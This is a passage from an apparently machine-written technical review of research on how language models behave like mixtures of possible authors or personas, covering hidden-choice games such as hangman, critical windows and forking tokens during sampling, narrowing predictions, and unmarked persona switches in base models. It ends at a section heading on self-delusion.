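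A total of 1 also doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number. At a temperature of 0.1, the same version of GPT-4o had a total of 0.985, but most of that came from the number 7, to which it said yes 90% of the time. This looks more like a habit of favoring 7 than a new choice in each game.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked two models to think of an object and then answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game stopped early if no object on the researchers' list of 60 fitted all the answers so far. GPT-4o Mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. An exact mixture over objects would never contradict itself, because it would give zero probability to any answer that fitted none of the remaining objects. The idea that a chatbot's answers stay consistent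 with one another is therefore an approximation that holds for a few dozen questions.

Huang and colleagues blame the contradictions mainly on the missing object, but their control experiment casts doubt on this. When they named the object for GPT-4o at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still failed in 72.5% of games. Much of the problem must come from making the comparisons or handling a long conversation.

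Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used a game in which a host picks a secret word and a player guesses its letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the host to reveal the word. In each of the others, they named a word and asked whether it was the secret word. The five words they named all fitted the letters so far and included the revealed word. A host passed by saying yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

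They tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3. These models write private reasoning before they answer, but chat systems usually delete it after each turn. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed.

| What the host could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Its earlier private reasoning as well | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
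| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The low scores in the first row fit the mixture account. If the host's weight is spread equally over the five words, each branch is a fresh draw, and the chance of one yes to the revealed word and four noes to the others is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. A private note puts all the weight on one word, so the branches agree.

The ways the models fail provide a closer check on whether they behave like a mixture. Baldelli and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, where a "yes" with an original probability of 20% is sampled only about 1% of the time. A correct mixture would then deny all five words in most games. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually denied every candidate, particularly in a related test in which it played a patient with a hidden illness. The larger one often confirmed several words in hangman, which a correct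 mixture would rarely do at such a low temperature because two words cannot both have more than half the weight.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a host cannot keep a secret if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose two words still fit, and the next guess needs a different reply for each. The host's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same for both words, so it cannot be right for both. The proof assumes that the host might have picked either word. A host that always picks "jazz", or that works out its word from the conversation by a fixed rule, can play without a note. Shanahan and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that a chatbot could record its object in the visible dialogue in coded form.

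The same gap in the proof matters for models that plan ahead. A network could prepare for words it will write several tokens later, and its activations would then contain something like a choice. But the network computes those activations from the text so far, so the same text always produces the same plan. If the plan were definite, regenerating the answer would give the same object every time. If regenerating gives different objects, the text had not fixed the object, although the network may still have made one much more likely than the others. For models that plan, the claim that "nothing had been fixed" therefore applies only when the regenerated answers differ.

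### Many ways to split one prediction

Each of these tests defines its sources in advance, as coins, personalities or players with a number. Otherwise, the claim that a model is a mixture could never be wrong, because any model is trivially a mixture of one source, itself. It is also a mixture with one source for each possible text, where each source writes only that text. Cleo Nardo called this the preferred basis problem, after the question in quantum mechanics of which set of states to use to describe a system.

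Splits between these extremes can also differ in who the authors are. Suppose a prompt leads to a review in 60% of samples and an advertisement in 40%. It is natural to describe these as the work of a reviewer and a copywriter. But they could also come from two freelancers who each write both reviews and advertisements, in the same style but in different proportions.

| Source | Starting weight | Share of reviews in its work | Weight after a review | Weight after an advertisement |
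|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Copywriter | 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Freelancer A | 60% | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Freelancer B | 40% | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% |

The freelancers also produce reviews with a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 60%. Both descriptions give every text the same probability, so no amount of sampling could favour one over the other. But they differ in whether the model ever settles on one author. A long text shows whether the reviewer or the copywriter wrote it, but never which freelancer did.

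De Finetti's theorem, which Falck and colleagues use, removes the ambiguity for coin flips. It states that if the order of an endless sequence carries no information, its probabilities are those of a mixture of sources that each draw every item independently. For flips, these sources are coins, and only one set of weights over them produces those probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary prose, because the order of the words matters.

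The choice then depends on what a split is for. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to write reviews and news articles as varied as those of a real population. The system draws a persona at random and adds it to the model's prompt along with a real example. The user can supply the personas, or the system can make them by clustering real texts and having a model describe each cluster. Bui and colleagues fitted the mixture weights to real texts, and the output matched those texts more closely than competing methods' output did. A different number of clusters would give different personas, so the close match does not show that these particular personas exist inside the model.

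The reviewer and the copywriter make a better pair than the freelancers because a text can reveal which of them is writing. Giving every text its own source also lets the guess settle, but it is useless for prediction. A helpful split has far fewer sources than texts, and a reader can predict much of what a source will write later from what it writes early on. "Advertisement" is a helpful source because a reader who recognizes an advertisement can expect a price, a slogan or a free trial.

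One split may also match something inside the network better than another does. In the encyclopedia experiment by Andreas, setting the network's state to the average for one type of author made it write as that author. The network's output alone could not have shown this. The steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues give similar evidence for a larger model, since one change to the activations shifted the answers to many different questions towards the same persona. But steering usually worked in only one or a few layers of a network, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether those models represent personas in some other way or whether their steering method had missed them.

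## Why is the choice of author often abrupt?

Evidence about an author can build up at a steady pace and still produce a sudden change in the guess. Evidence adds up in log-odds, and converting log-odds into a probability bends a straight line into an S. If L is the log-odds of one source against all the others, in bits, the source's weight is

W = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L))

Suppose a parody starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000, and every sentence adds one bit in its favour.

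| Sentences so far | Odds of parody | Weight of parody |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 10 | even | 50% |
| 13 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 15 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

The first seven sentences raise the source's weight by 11 percentage points, and the next six raise it by 78. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 6.3 bits of evidence, whatever weight the source started with, and that may take only a small part of a long text.

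In practice, some words also give much more evidence than others. Words like "the" and "and" add almost none, but in the invented review example, three words about a toaster supplied 5.6 of the 7.6 bits that favoured parody over review. Such informative words shorten the steep part of the S to a step or two. The Waluigi conjecture, that one line can expose a character's pretence, relies on them.

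Sudden reversals should still be rare. Because a source's weight is a martingale, a source with 5% of the weight has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 95%. If it got there more often, its average weight would be above 5%. Most abrupt changes should therefore occur when the guess is still uncertain, such as when a weight goes from 50% to 95%, and few should overturn a confident guess.

This limit applies only at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, if two sources open with different words, a shift in their weights from 49% and 51% to 51% and 49% switches every text from one source to the other.

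### Cutting off the end of a story

Li and colleagues study abrupt changes by taking a text that a model has written, cutting off the end, and having the same model write a new ending. In their illustration, a model writes stories about cats or dogs. If the cut removes only the last few words of a cat story, the new version will probably be about a cat too. A longer cut may remove the first mention of the cat, and the new version may then be about a dog. Repeating this many times from the same cut gives an estimate of how likely the story is, at that point, to be about a cat.

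Their main theorem covers groups of sources within larger groups. Suppose the model also writes about trains, so that cat stories belong to a larger group of pet stories. The theorem compares what is left of the stories after a cut, using total variation distance (TV). This is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For a small error ε, two cuts matter:

- T_end is the shortest cut after which the openings of cat stories look like those of pet stories in general: TV(cat openings, pet openings) ≤ ε
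- T_start is the longest cut after which the openings of pet stories still look unlike those of train stories: TV(pet openings, train openings) ≥ 1 − ε²

For any cut between T_end and T_start,

TV(rewritten cat stories, pet stories) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, R) / √2)

where R is the weight of trains divided by the weight of pets. In words, if a cut removes every sign of the cat but leaves clear signs of a pet, the rewritten stories will have cats and dogs in their usual proportions.

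The proof first shows that the shortened cat stories are nearly indistinguishable from shortened pet stories, and that running the same model on both cannot make them easier to tell apart. It then shows that, given the openings, the full model puts almost no weight on trains, so it continues them much as a writer of pet stories would. With ε at 0.05 and equal weights for pets and trains, the bound is 0.085. If pets have 10% of the weight, the bound rises to 0.37, so the theorem is less informative about rare groups.

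A critical window is the stretch in which a text goes from a larger group, such as pet stories, to a smaller one within it, such as cat stories. It starts at the last point where the beginnings of cat stories still look like those of pet stories in general. It ends at the first point where they clearly differ from everything else the model writes. A text can have several windows in a row, for example as it narrows to pets, then to cats, then to a particular cat.

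The theorem needs few assumptions. The sources can have any form, and the theorem concerns the model's own distribution, not its training data. The new endings must come from that same distribution, and each longer cut must leave less information than the one before. However, the theorem does not guarantee an abrupt choice. Li and colleagues note that T_end can be larger than T_start, in which case the bound applies to no cut. The theorem also does not limit the length of a window.

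They calculate the window's length for specific examples. One example models the solution of a maths problem as a series of steps forward or back. A strong solver steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's length is proportional to 1/Δ² and does not depend on the length of the text. If the two solvers step forward 55% and 45% of the time, it takes about 147 steps for the expected evidence to move the guess from even odds to 95% certainty. At 60% and 40%, it takes about 36. A window of 147 steps fills most of a 200-step text but under 2% of a 10,000-step one, so whether a choice looks abrupt depends partly on the length of the text.

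The window also describes a group of texts, so it can be wide even when the choice in each text is abrupt. If some cat stories introduce the cat in the first line and others in the last, the group's window is as long as the story, although each story may change at a single word.

### Windows in three chat models

Li and colleagues first tested their method by giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct five sentences to complete, each with two options, such as pizza or sushi. They then cut its answers at different points and resampled, using 10,000 generations. The chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly at the first letters of each choice. The rigid format left few other places for a jump, so the test mainly confirms that the method finds choices whose positions are already known.

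The second test used ordinary reasoning by the same Llama model, along with Microsoft's Phi-3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Li and colleagues took 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks and had the models solve them step by step. They cut each solution at a series of points and sampled 100 new continuations from each cut. They counted a critical window whenever the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. With 100 samples, chance alone would hardly ever produce such a rise. On MATH, a set of competition problems, windows occurred in 42.2% of Llama's solutions, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen's.

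Solutions with a window were less accurate in every case. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 53 | 50 | 38 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 73 | 28 | 40 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| MATH | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44 | 42 | 55 |

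Much of this difference in accuracy may come from how a window is defined. An answer's chance can rise by more than 50 percentage points only if it started below 50%, so a window marks an answer that the model would usually not have reached from the earlier cut. Questions that a model reliably gets right therefore have no windows, and the gap in accuracy would appear even if windows caused no errors.

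Some windows contain an identifiable mistake. One question asks how many quadrilaterals can be formed using the corners and centre of a regular pentagon as vertices. Qwen's window covers the false claim that the centre must be one of the four vertices, which leads to the answer 10 instead of 15.

### Single tokens that change the outcome

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled at every token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which appeared two months before Li and colleagues' paper. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model trained to follow instructions. For each question, they produced one answer by greedy decoding. At each token of that answer, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to extract the final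 answers. From these they estimated the probability of each answer at each point in the text, and they used a statistical model to detect sudden changes in it. They call a token that causes such a change a forking token.

In one text, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain date in 1972. For 33 tokens, the most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then it wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and almost all the probability moved to that wrong answer.

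Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, they found at least one sudden change in 63% of texts. The figure was 43% on MMLU, 32% on HotpotQA (which requires combining facts), 30% on AQuA and 27% on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems). It was 7% for short stories and zero for a simple puzzle about turning over a coin. A text may have no sudden change because the outcome was settled from the start, as it was with the coin. In many of the name puzzles, the change came only as the model wrote out the answer.

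Some of the forks were ordinary tokens. In a problem about electricity costs, an opening bracket before an aside made $3,528 the most likely answer, although the correct answer was 21. In another text, the choice between "that" and "who" mattered. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. After "There are 4 friends", the model's first choice was a comma, and its solution then left out the host of the party. With "invited" instead, it counted the host and got the right answer. These are three hand-picked cases, and the paper does not claim that the token alone caused the difference.

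Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relation between a token's probability and how likely it was to be a fork. That result has limits, because the greedy text always took the likeliest token and so never included a really improbable one. A nearly certain token cannot be a fork, either. The probability of an outcome is a martingale, so

P(outcome before) = q · P(outcome after this token) + (1 − q) · P(outcome after any other)

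where q is the token's probability. The token can therefore change the probability of an outcome by at most 1 − q. If q is 0.95, the change cannot exceed 5 percentage points. A sudden change that the statistical model places at such a token probably belongs to a neighbouring token or comes from noise.

Sampling noise can look like a sudden change, as *Forking Fast* (2026) warns. With 30 samples, the estimated probability of an outcome with a 50% chance is typically off by about 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast*, which tries to get the same results from fewer samples, uses a statistical model that assumes long stable stretches separated by jumps, the pattern Bigelow and colleagues had reported. This model suits texts that do jump, but it could miss slow drift.

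A quicker way to look for forks is to find tokens where the model's prediction is very uncertain, but this can mislead. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that the uncertainty may be between words that mean the same, such as "company" and "company's", and may have no effect on the rest of the text. Resampling avoids this problem because it compares the text that follows each choice.

Sudden changes in the greedy text also don't fully show how open the outcome was. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a text would reach its end without drawing an alternative that led to a very different spread of outcomes. The average chance ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA, and was 27% for stories. Most of these alternatives were individually unlikely, and passing one by changes the remaining probabilities only slightly. As expected of a martingale, the leading outcome therefore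 has many small gains and an occasional large loss.

Of the seven tasks, the stories are the closest to a question about authorship. The model received a first sentence and had to finish with one of two endings. Some stories changed suddenly from one ending to the other, but gradual drift was much more common than in the other tasks. This is thin evidence, from 30 stories and one model, but it suggests that the abrupt changes seen in answers to problems may not be typical of fiction.

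### Fewer plausible next tokens

If a text settles on one source, its next token might also become easier to predict. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is defined by

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of an N-token continuation, measured with natural logarithms. If every step is a choice between four equally likely tokens, B is 4. Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 samples per prompt, mainly with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included news articles, stories and exam questions.

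In most cases, the branching factor fell as the text went on, both in base models and in the chat models made from them. It was usually two to five times lower in the chat models, and the gap could be larger at the very start of a text, with values as far apart as 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its chat version.

The model's predictions also narrowed when the prompt was a string of random characters. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. The branching factor rose sharply where the random tokens ended and the model's own writing resumed, then fell again. They conclude that a model's predictions tend to narrow as it continues from its own text, whether or not the text means anything. Narrowing alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has identified an author.

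The mathematics of mixtures gives the same warning. The uncertainty about the next token has two parts:

uncertainty about next token = average uncertainty within each source + information the token gives about the source

Only the second part disappears when the guess settles, and its total is limited. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% for a review, an advertisement and a parody, the uncertainty about the source is 1.3 bits, and the whole text cannot reveal more than that on average. A fall in the branching factor from four to two removes one bit at every later token, or 100 bits over 100 tokens, which is far more than settling on one of three sources could account for. Most of the fall would have to come from each source becoming more predictable as its text continues, unless the text was also settling among a vast number of finer possibilities, such as topics and plots.

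Yang and colleagues also present evidence that a text becomes locked in. They took solutions to MMLU questions by a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, cut them after 25 or 200 tokens, and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped in both cases, and more sharply with the later cut. This is puzzling because, if the original and new endings come from the same model with the same settings, the rewritten solutions have exactly the same distribution as the originals, so their average accuracy should be the same too. The drop suggests that the two sets were selected, sampled or scored differently, and until that difference is known, the drop is weak evidence that a text becomes locked in.

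### Finding where a text commits to an author

Most of these studies track the answer to a problem, which may depend on one step of the working. An author affects the wording of every sentence, so evidence about the author can start earlier and come from many more tokens. This may make the change less abrupt.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) measures how much each added token changes the default meaning of a text's continuations. It samples 20 continuations at each position and has a Claude Opus model judge them. The same procedure would work with a judge that identified authors.

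*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures personas token by token, but without resampling. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered a question about the stars in the role of a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. The experimenters then measured the surprise of each answer, meaning how improbable it was, under a prompt for a generic helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original role prompt. By token 80, the gap had narrowed. The paper interprets this as weight moving from the assistant to the role.

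A mixture would produce such a narrowing. If the generic prompt gives the pirate a weight of 1 in 1,000, the extra surprise over the whole text cannot exceed about 10 bits, so the extra surprise per token has to fade. But the narrowing may also come from the model adapting to words that recur in the text. The measurement is also a running average from the first token, so even a sudden change would look gradual.

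A direct test could begin with the review prompt used earlier. An experimenter would sample several hundred complete texts from a base model at a temperature of 1, since greedy decoding would leave out the less likely authors. They would then cut each text after every token and sample perhaps 100 new endings from each cut. A judge, checked beforehand on human texts of known origin, would label each ending as the work of a reviewer, a copywriter or a comedian. The judge should not see the text before the cut, because a phrase such as "Try it free" there could decide the label by itself. Hiding that text would also reveal any persona switch, in which the ending no longer matches the opening.

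The share of endings with each label estimates the weight of each source. The experimenter could place the commitment at the first token after which at least 95% of the endings have the same label. If the model's updating is exact, the chance that the leading source's weight will ever fall back to 50% is then at most 1 in 10.

We can also use the martingale property to check the measurements. If the average share after the next token differs from the share before it by more than the sampling noise, there is a problem with the judge or the sampling.

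With 100 endings, an estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to detect a 50-point jump at one token, but a drift of one point per token would be detectable only over a longer stretch. Sampling 100 endings of 100 tokens each at every cut in a 300-token text takes 3 million tokens, about three times what Bigelow and colleagues used per text.

The judge could label the same endings separately for the kind of document, the author and the speaking character, since these may settle at different points. Measuring the branching factor on the same texts would show how much of the narrowing concerns authorship. If the branching factor halves while the endings stay split 60 to 40 between reviewers and copywriters, the text has become more predictable but the author is still uncertain.

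## What persona switches have been seen in base models?

A persona switch is an unannounced change of persona or author within a text. A letter in a novel is not a switch if its heading names the writer. Most reports of switches in base models come from people who were using the models for something else, such as writing fiction. They usually published the samples they liked best and did not count how often the author changed. The few counts that exist are of related behavior, such as how often a base model writes the wrong kind of document or writes as an AI. Better-known cases, such as Bing's Sydney persona, involve chat products whose models had further training.

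### Stories that stop being stories

Some of the earliest cases involve GPT-3. *AI Fan Fiction* (2020), a blog post presenting a GPT-3 story in the style of Terry Pratchett, reports that when a story reached its end, the model often left blank lines, wrote "The End", or went on to reviews and comments. The blogger had regenerated passages many times, so "often" is an impression, not a measured rate. In another selected sample, GPT-3 completed Poe's "The Raven" and then added a commentary about "a young poet".

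An earlier post on the same blog, *GPT-3* (2020), does give a count. Each prompt consisted of an introductory line, an invented title and an invented author. The blogger published the first five stories for each of four introductory lines, which ranged from "Here is an award winning short story:" to "Here is a short story from fanfiction.net:". Getting those 20 stories took 24 attempts, because four (17%) produced something else, such as a summary or a copyright notice. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%.

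The four failures are not clearly persona switches, because a title and an author's name can also introduce a summary or a copyright page. One of the 20 published stories is closer to a clear switch, because it opens with a bracketed note from someone who says they found the story elsewhere, and then the story begins.

The blogger lists a temperature of 75, presumably meaning 0.75, and a frequency penalty of 1. The penalty lowers a word's probability each time it appears. This favours new vocabulary, which could itself encourage a change of subject or genre.

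### Narrators who mention a language model

The narrator in a base model's text sometimes says that a language model wrote it. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from janus, who was using GPT-3 to draft documentation for a writing tool called Loom. The text repeated "and" on line after line, then continued, "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model."

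The post attributes this to GPT-3's training data, which included online discussions of GPT-2, an earlier model. Many of those discussions quoted GPT-2's repetitive output, so a page of repeated "and"s is good evidence that the document is about a language model. The narrator was nearly right about where the text came from, but the model could have inferred this without recognising its own writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* cites work in which some models with assistant training could identify text they had generated, while base models could not.

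Janus also described stories whose characters begin to suspect they are fictional. According to janus, this happens most often after a mistake, such as a character in a Victorian story taking out a mobile phone. The model continues as if a human author had put the phone there on purpose, and the characters start to wonder whether they are in a dream or a simulation.

The post gives no counts for either pattern, and it calls its most striking example, a Harry Potter story about books with self-aware characters, a "rigged demo". Janus chose among several continuations as the story grew, then picked a favourite from many such stories, and the blogger quoted the best parts. A writer who picks the best of four continuations at each of 20 points ends up with one of about a trillion possible texts. The story shows that GPT-3 could produce such passages with help, but not how often it would do so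 without that help.

One of the post's examples comes from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write cheerful text, not from a base model. It ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt. Once it inserted a row of asterisks, like a section break in a novel, and began a new chapter at a wedding.

### Assistant-like text in recent base models

Text from chatbots became common online after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a base model trained on later data can imitate an assistant without any assistant training. Some developers also add instruction-style dialogues to the data they use to train base models.

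Lin, a researcher who built a demo for chatting with base models, noticed that the base version of Llama-3-8B often generated the claim that OpenAI had built it. Meta built the model, so the claim probably came from ChatGPT conversations in the training data. Lin mentioned this in passing and gave no count, and the demo's prompts were designed to make a base model behave as an assistant.

The best counts come from *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which compares two families of models whose training data is public. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which was assembled before chatbot conversations were common, and OLMo 2 was trained on newer data that includes them. Šekrst used ten questions about inner life, each in five framings, and sampled 25 continuations of every combination. She repeated this at many points during training and counted the continuations written in the first person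 as an AI.

| Model | Continuations | Speaking as an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 42,500 | 0.15% |
| OLMo 2 base, 1 billion parameters | 40,000 | 1.9% |
| OLMo 2 after assistant training | 1,250 | 33.8% |

Šekrst read all 62 Pythia cases and judged them accidental. In OLMo's base model, 74% of the cases came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. Those are not persona switches, since a chatbot is expected to speak in such a story. When the prompt was just a question followed by "A:", only 0.8% of continuations were written as an AI speaking.

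OLMo's higher rate fits the idea that newer training data makes a model more likely to write as an AI assistant, but OLMo is also larger than this Pythia model and was trained on far more text. The counts also give little evidence about switches partway through a text, because they record whether an AI speaks but not whether someone else was speaking before it. Šekrst's archive keeps only the first 300 characters of each continuation, so any later switch would be missing from it.

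The newer data did not make a chatbot's denial of feelings a default response, although Šekrst had expected it to. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a collection close to OLMo's training data, and 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues used for the first stage of assistant training. After the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", OLMo's base model almost always gave "feelings" a probability below 2%, and it came to give "access" about 95%. The first stage of assistant training raised the probability of "feelings" to 25%.

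This test is somewhat ambiguous because chatbots also often say "I don't have access." A high probability for "access" could come from ordinary English, as Šekrst argues, or partly from a chatbot explaining that it cannot browse the web. OLMo's base model rarely produces first-person AI text when given the plain question, which is better evidence that it does not write as an assistant by default.

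*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that base models steered towards the assistant speak mostly as helpful kinds of people. Counting only first-person claims to be an AI would miss this part of an assistant's voice. The result fits Anthropic's persona selection model, in which assistant training builds on characters that a base model can already produce.

Larger base models can produce a full chatbot conversation from a single line. *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* gave DeepSeek v3.1's base model the opening "The following is a conversation between a Human and", followed by Grok-5, Claude-5 or GPT-5. It sampled 50 completions of up to 2,000 tokens for each name, at a temperature of 1. One simulated GPT-5 replied that as an AI language model it had no feelings, the formula Šekrst looked for. Another claimed to be conscious.

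The prompt calls for an AI speaker, so the AI's voice does not count as a persona switch. Less expectedly, a couple of completions became stories about AI or excerpts from research papers, and in others the "human" turned out to be another language model. One of these, called Prometheus, began a reply to Grok-5 with "As a large language model". The experimenter suggests this happens because the web contains many conversations between chatbots. Another possibility is that assistant phrases are so common in the chat transcripts the model learned from that it produces them for both speakers.

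A stranger completion began with a profile of Kamille Wang, a 21-year-old student at Duke University. It continued with an "Email Document" in which Kamille had met her husband at Texas A&M, and the couple had several children and many grandchildren.

The experimenter counted all 150 prompts but did not count the persona switches. The experimenter set aside the stories and paper excerpts, had Claude models summarise the completions and flag some for review, and chose the most typical examples by hand. Another user of the same base model, who generated about 30 responses in chat formats, reported that the model often confused the roles. For example, when a user's message offered to grant the chatbot one wish, the chatbot replied that it could not grant wishes. Adding a comment to the prompt saying who was making the wish helped to prevent this.

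### A pilot study of self-talk

A small exploratory pilot, posted on a web forum, tested how much prompting a base model needs before it takes on a role. It used a compressed copy of the base Llama-3-8B. A program repeatedly fed the model's output back to it under increasingly structured headers, with about 20 runs per condition.

With an empty prompt or a single token, the model produced no structured text, and a single token mostly led to repetition. Role-based text appeared consistently only after a minimal instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." Even then, the model mostly repeated the instruction before moving on to lines such as "I will fire my entire staff." When the header included "User: Hello", the output included "The assistant is the name of the assistant."

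This is what we would expect if the model's predictions reflect a mixture of authors. An empty prompt could begin almost any document, and few documents are chatbot conversations. The sentence "You are a helpful assistant" seldom appears outside such conversations.

The experiment has serious limits, though. Finding nothing in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The program identified roles and goals by searching for fixed patterns. Its pattern for goals included "goal", which a football report would match, and its pattern for initiative included "I will", which matches the threat to fire the staff. Text from the command-line software contaminated the first set of runs, and the experimenter had not yet repeated them without it. The main runs used only one base model.

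The informal reports agree with the pilot study on one point. Lin's demo and the DeepSeek prompts both called for an assistant's reply, and the models responded as assistants. None of these reports documents a novel or news article that turned into a chatbot's answer halfway through.

### Three explanations of a switch

A switch may be a shift in the weights the model gives to a fixed set of possible sources. For example, a title and an author's name could begin either a story or a summary, and the next few words favour the summary. The whole text then has one author, and only the model's guess about that author has changed. GPT-3's summaries and copyright notices are probably examples of this. A critical window can make this kind of change abrupt.

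A single training document may have several writers. A page on a fan fiction site contains a story by one person and reviews by several others, so a model trained on such pages will sometimes write reviews after "The End". In the mixture, the source is the whole page. Quotations and comment threads also change the writer within a page, and software that extracts text from web pages may remove the names and lines that marked each new speaker.

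Developers also pack unrelated documents into one training sequence, usually separated by a special end-of-document token. Most sampling programs stop at that token. If a program continues past it without displaying it, the reader sees one document turn into another for no apparent reason.

Or the program may have sampled an unlikely token, and the model then made sense of it. The phone in the Victorian story is janus's example. Suppose that after the opening, an ordinary historical novel has 99% of the weight and a time-travel story has 1%. At a certain point, the historical novel would mention a phone once in 10 million cases and the time-travel story once in 10,000. The phone's probability under the mixture is then

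0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000011

The time-travel story contributes about 91% of this, so if a phone appears, the story's weight rises from 1% to 91%. So far, this is an ordinary change in weight, and a phone would be good evidence of time travel.

A real network is less exact. If it gives the phone a probability of 0.00001, phones will appear in its samples about nine times as often as in human writing, and most of them will be mistakes. But the model still predicts the next token as if an author had chosen the phone, so stories that turn to time travel in this way will also be about nine times as common.

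As with the coin flips, small errors add up. At an average of one such error per 1,000 tokens, about 86% of 2,000-token texts would contain at least one. This may partly explain why many of the DeepSeek completions, which were long and sampled at temperature 1, were incoherent.

### Telling the explanations apart

A single transcript rarely shows which explanation is right, but an experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can test them.

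| Test | Weights moved | Training text changes hands | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the text before the change | It also fits the new author | It fits the old author | It fits the old author |
| Find where the change happens | Wherever informative words occur | At endings, quotations and other boundaries | Just after a very improbable token |
| Cut just before the change and resample | The new author often returns | Changes often recur at the same boundary | The change rarely recurs |
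| Compare with similar human documents | Equally common | Equally common | More common in the model's text |

The comparison with human documents matters most, because an improbable token can also be a legitimate clue, like the toaster in the invented review. An experimenter could also repeat the sampling with the least likely tokens removed. That should prevent most switches caused by a stray token, but reviews would still follow "The End" because they are likely there.

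The transcript alone does not show why the model wrote two versions of Kamille Wang. The heading "Email Document" marks a boundary, so a change of author there is normal, but that does not explain why the new author gives Kamille a different university and a family. Sampling the email many more times from just after its heading would help narrow down the cause. If most of the new emails matched the profile, the best explanation would be an unlikely token early in the original email. If most contradicted it, the model probably failed to carry the facts across the boundary, or it learned from documents with similar contradictions.

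### Measuring how often switches happen

None of these reports gives a rate of persona switches for any base model. To measure one, an experimenter could take the openings of several thousand human documents in known genres, leaving out any the model saw in training. The model would continue each opening for 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, with no frequency penalty and no removal of unlikely tokens. The experimenter would record each end-of-document token and have the model continue past it, to count the persona switches there separately.

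A judge would then compare passages from different parts of each text and decide whether the author, the kind of document or the speaking character had changed. The judge would also note whether each change was marked, for instance by a heading or a username. This would give the number of unmarked changes per 1,000 tokens for each genre.

The judge would need testing too. Running it on books by a single author would measure how often it reports a switch that isn't there, and running it on documents spliced together from two authors would measure how many switches it misses. False alarms could easily outnumber real switches. If 1% of 2,000 texts contain a switch, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of the other texts would produce about 40 false alarms, compared with 20 texts that really contain one.

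The same judge should also read the original human continuations of these openings, because web pages and novels change voice too. Only the difference between the model's switch rate and the human texts' rate would show how many switches come from the model's own mistakes.

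## What goes wrong when a model treats its own words as evidence?

The mobile phone in janus's Victorian story would be good evidence of time travel if a novelist had put it there. If the sampling program drew the word by a fluke, it isn't evidence of anything, but a base model revises its guess about the author in the same way. The model learned from words that other people chose, usually for a reason, so it learned to infer things about writers from their words. Its training didn't teach it to make an exception for words it drew itself. The resulting error is called self-delusion, which means treating one's own randomly chosen output as evidence about a fact one did not know when choosing it.

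### The prize and the frog

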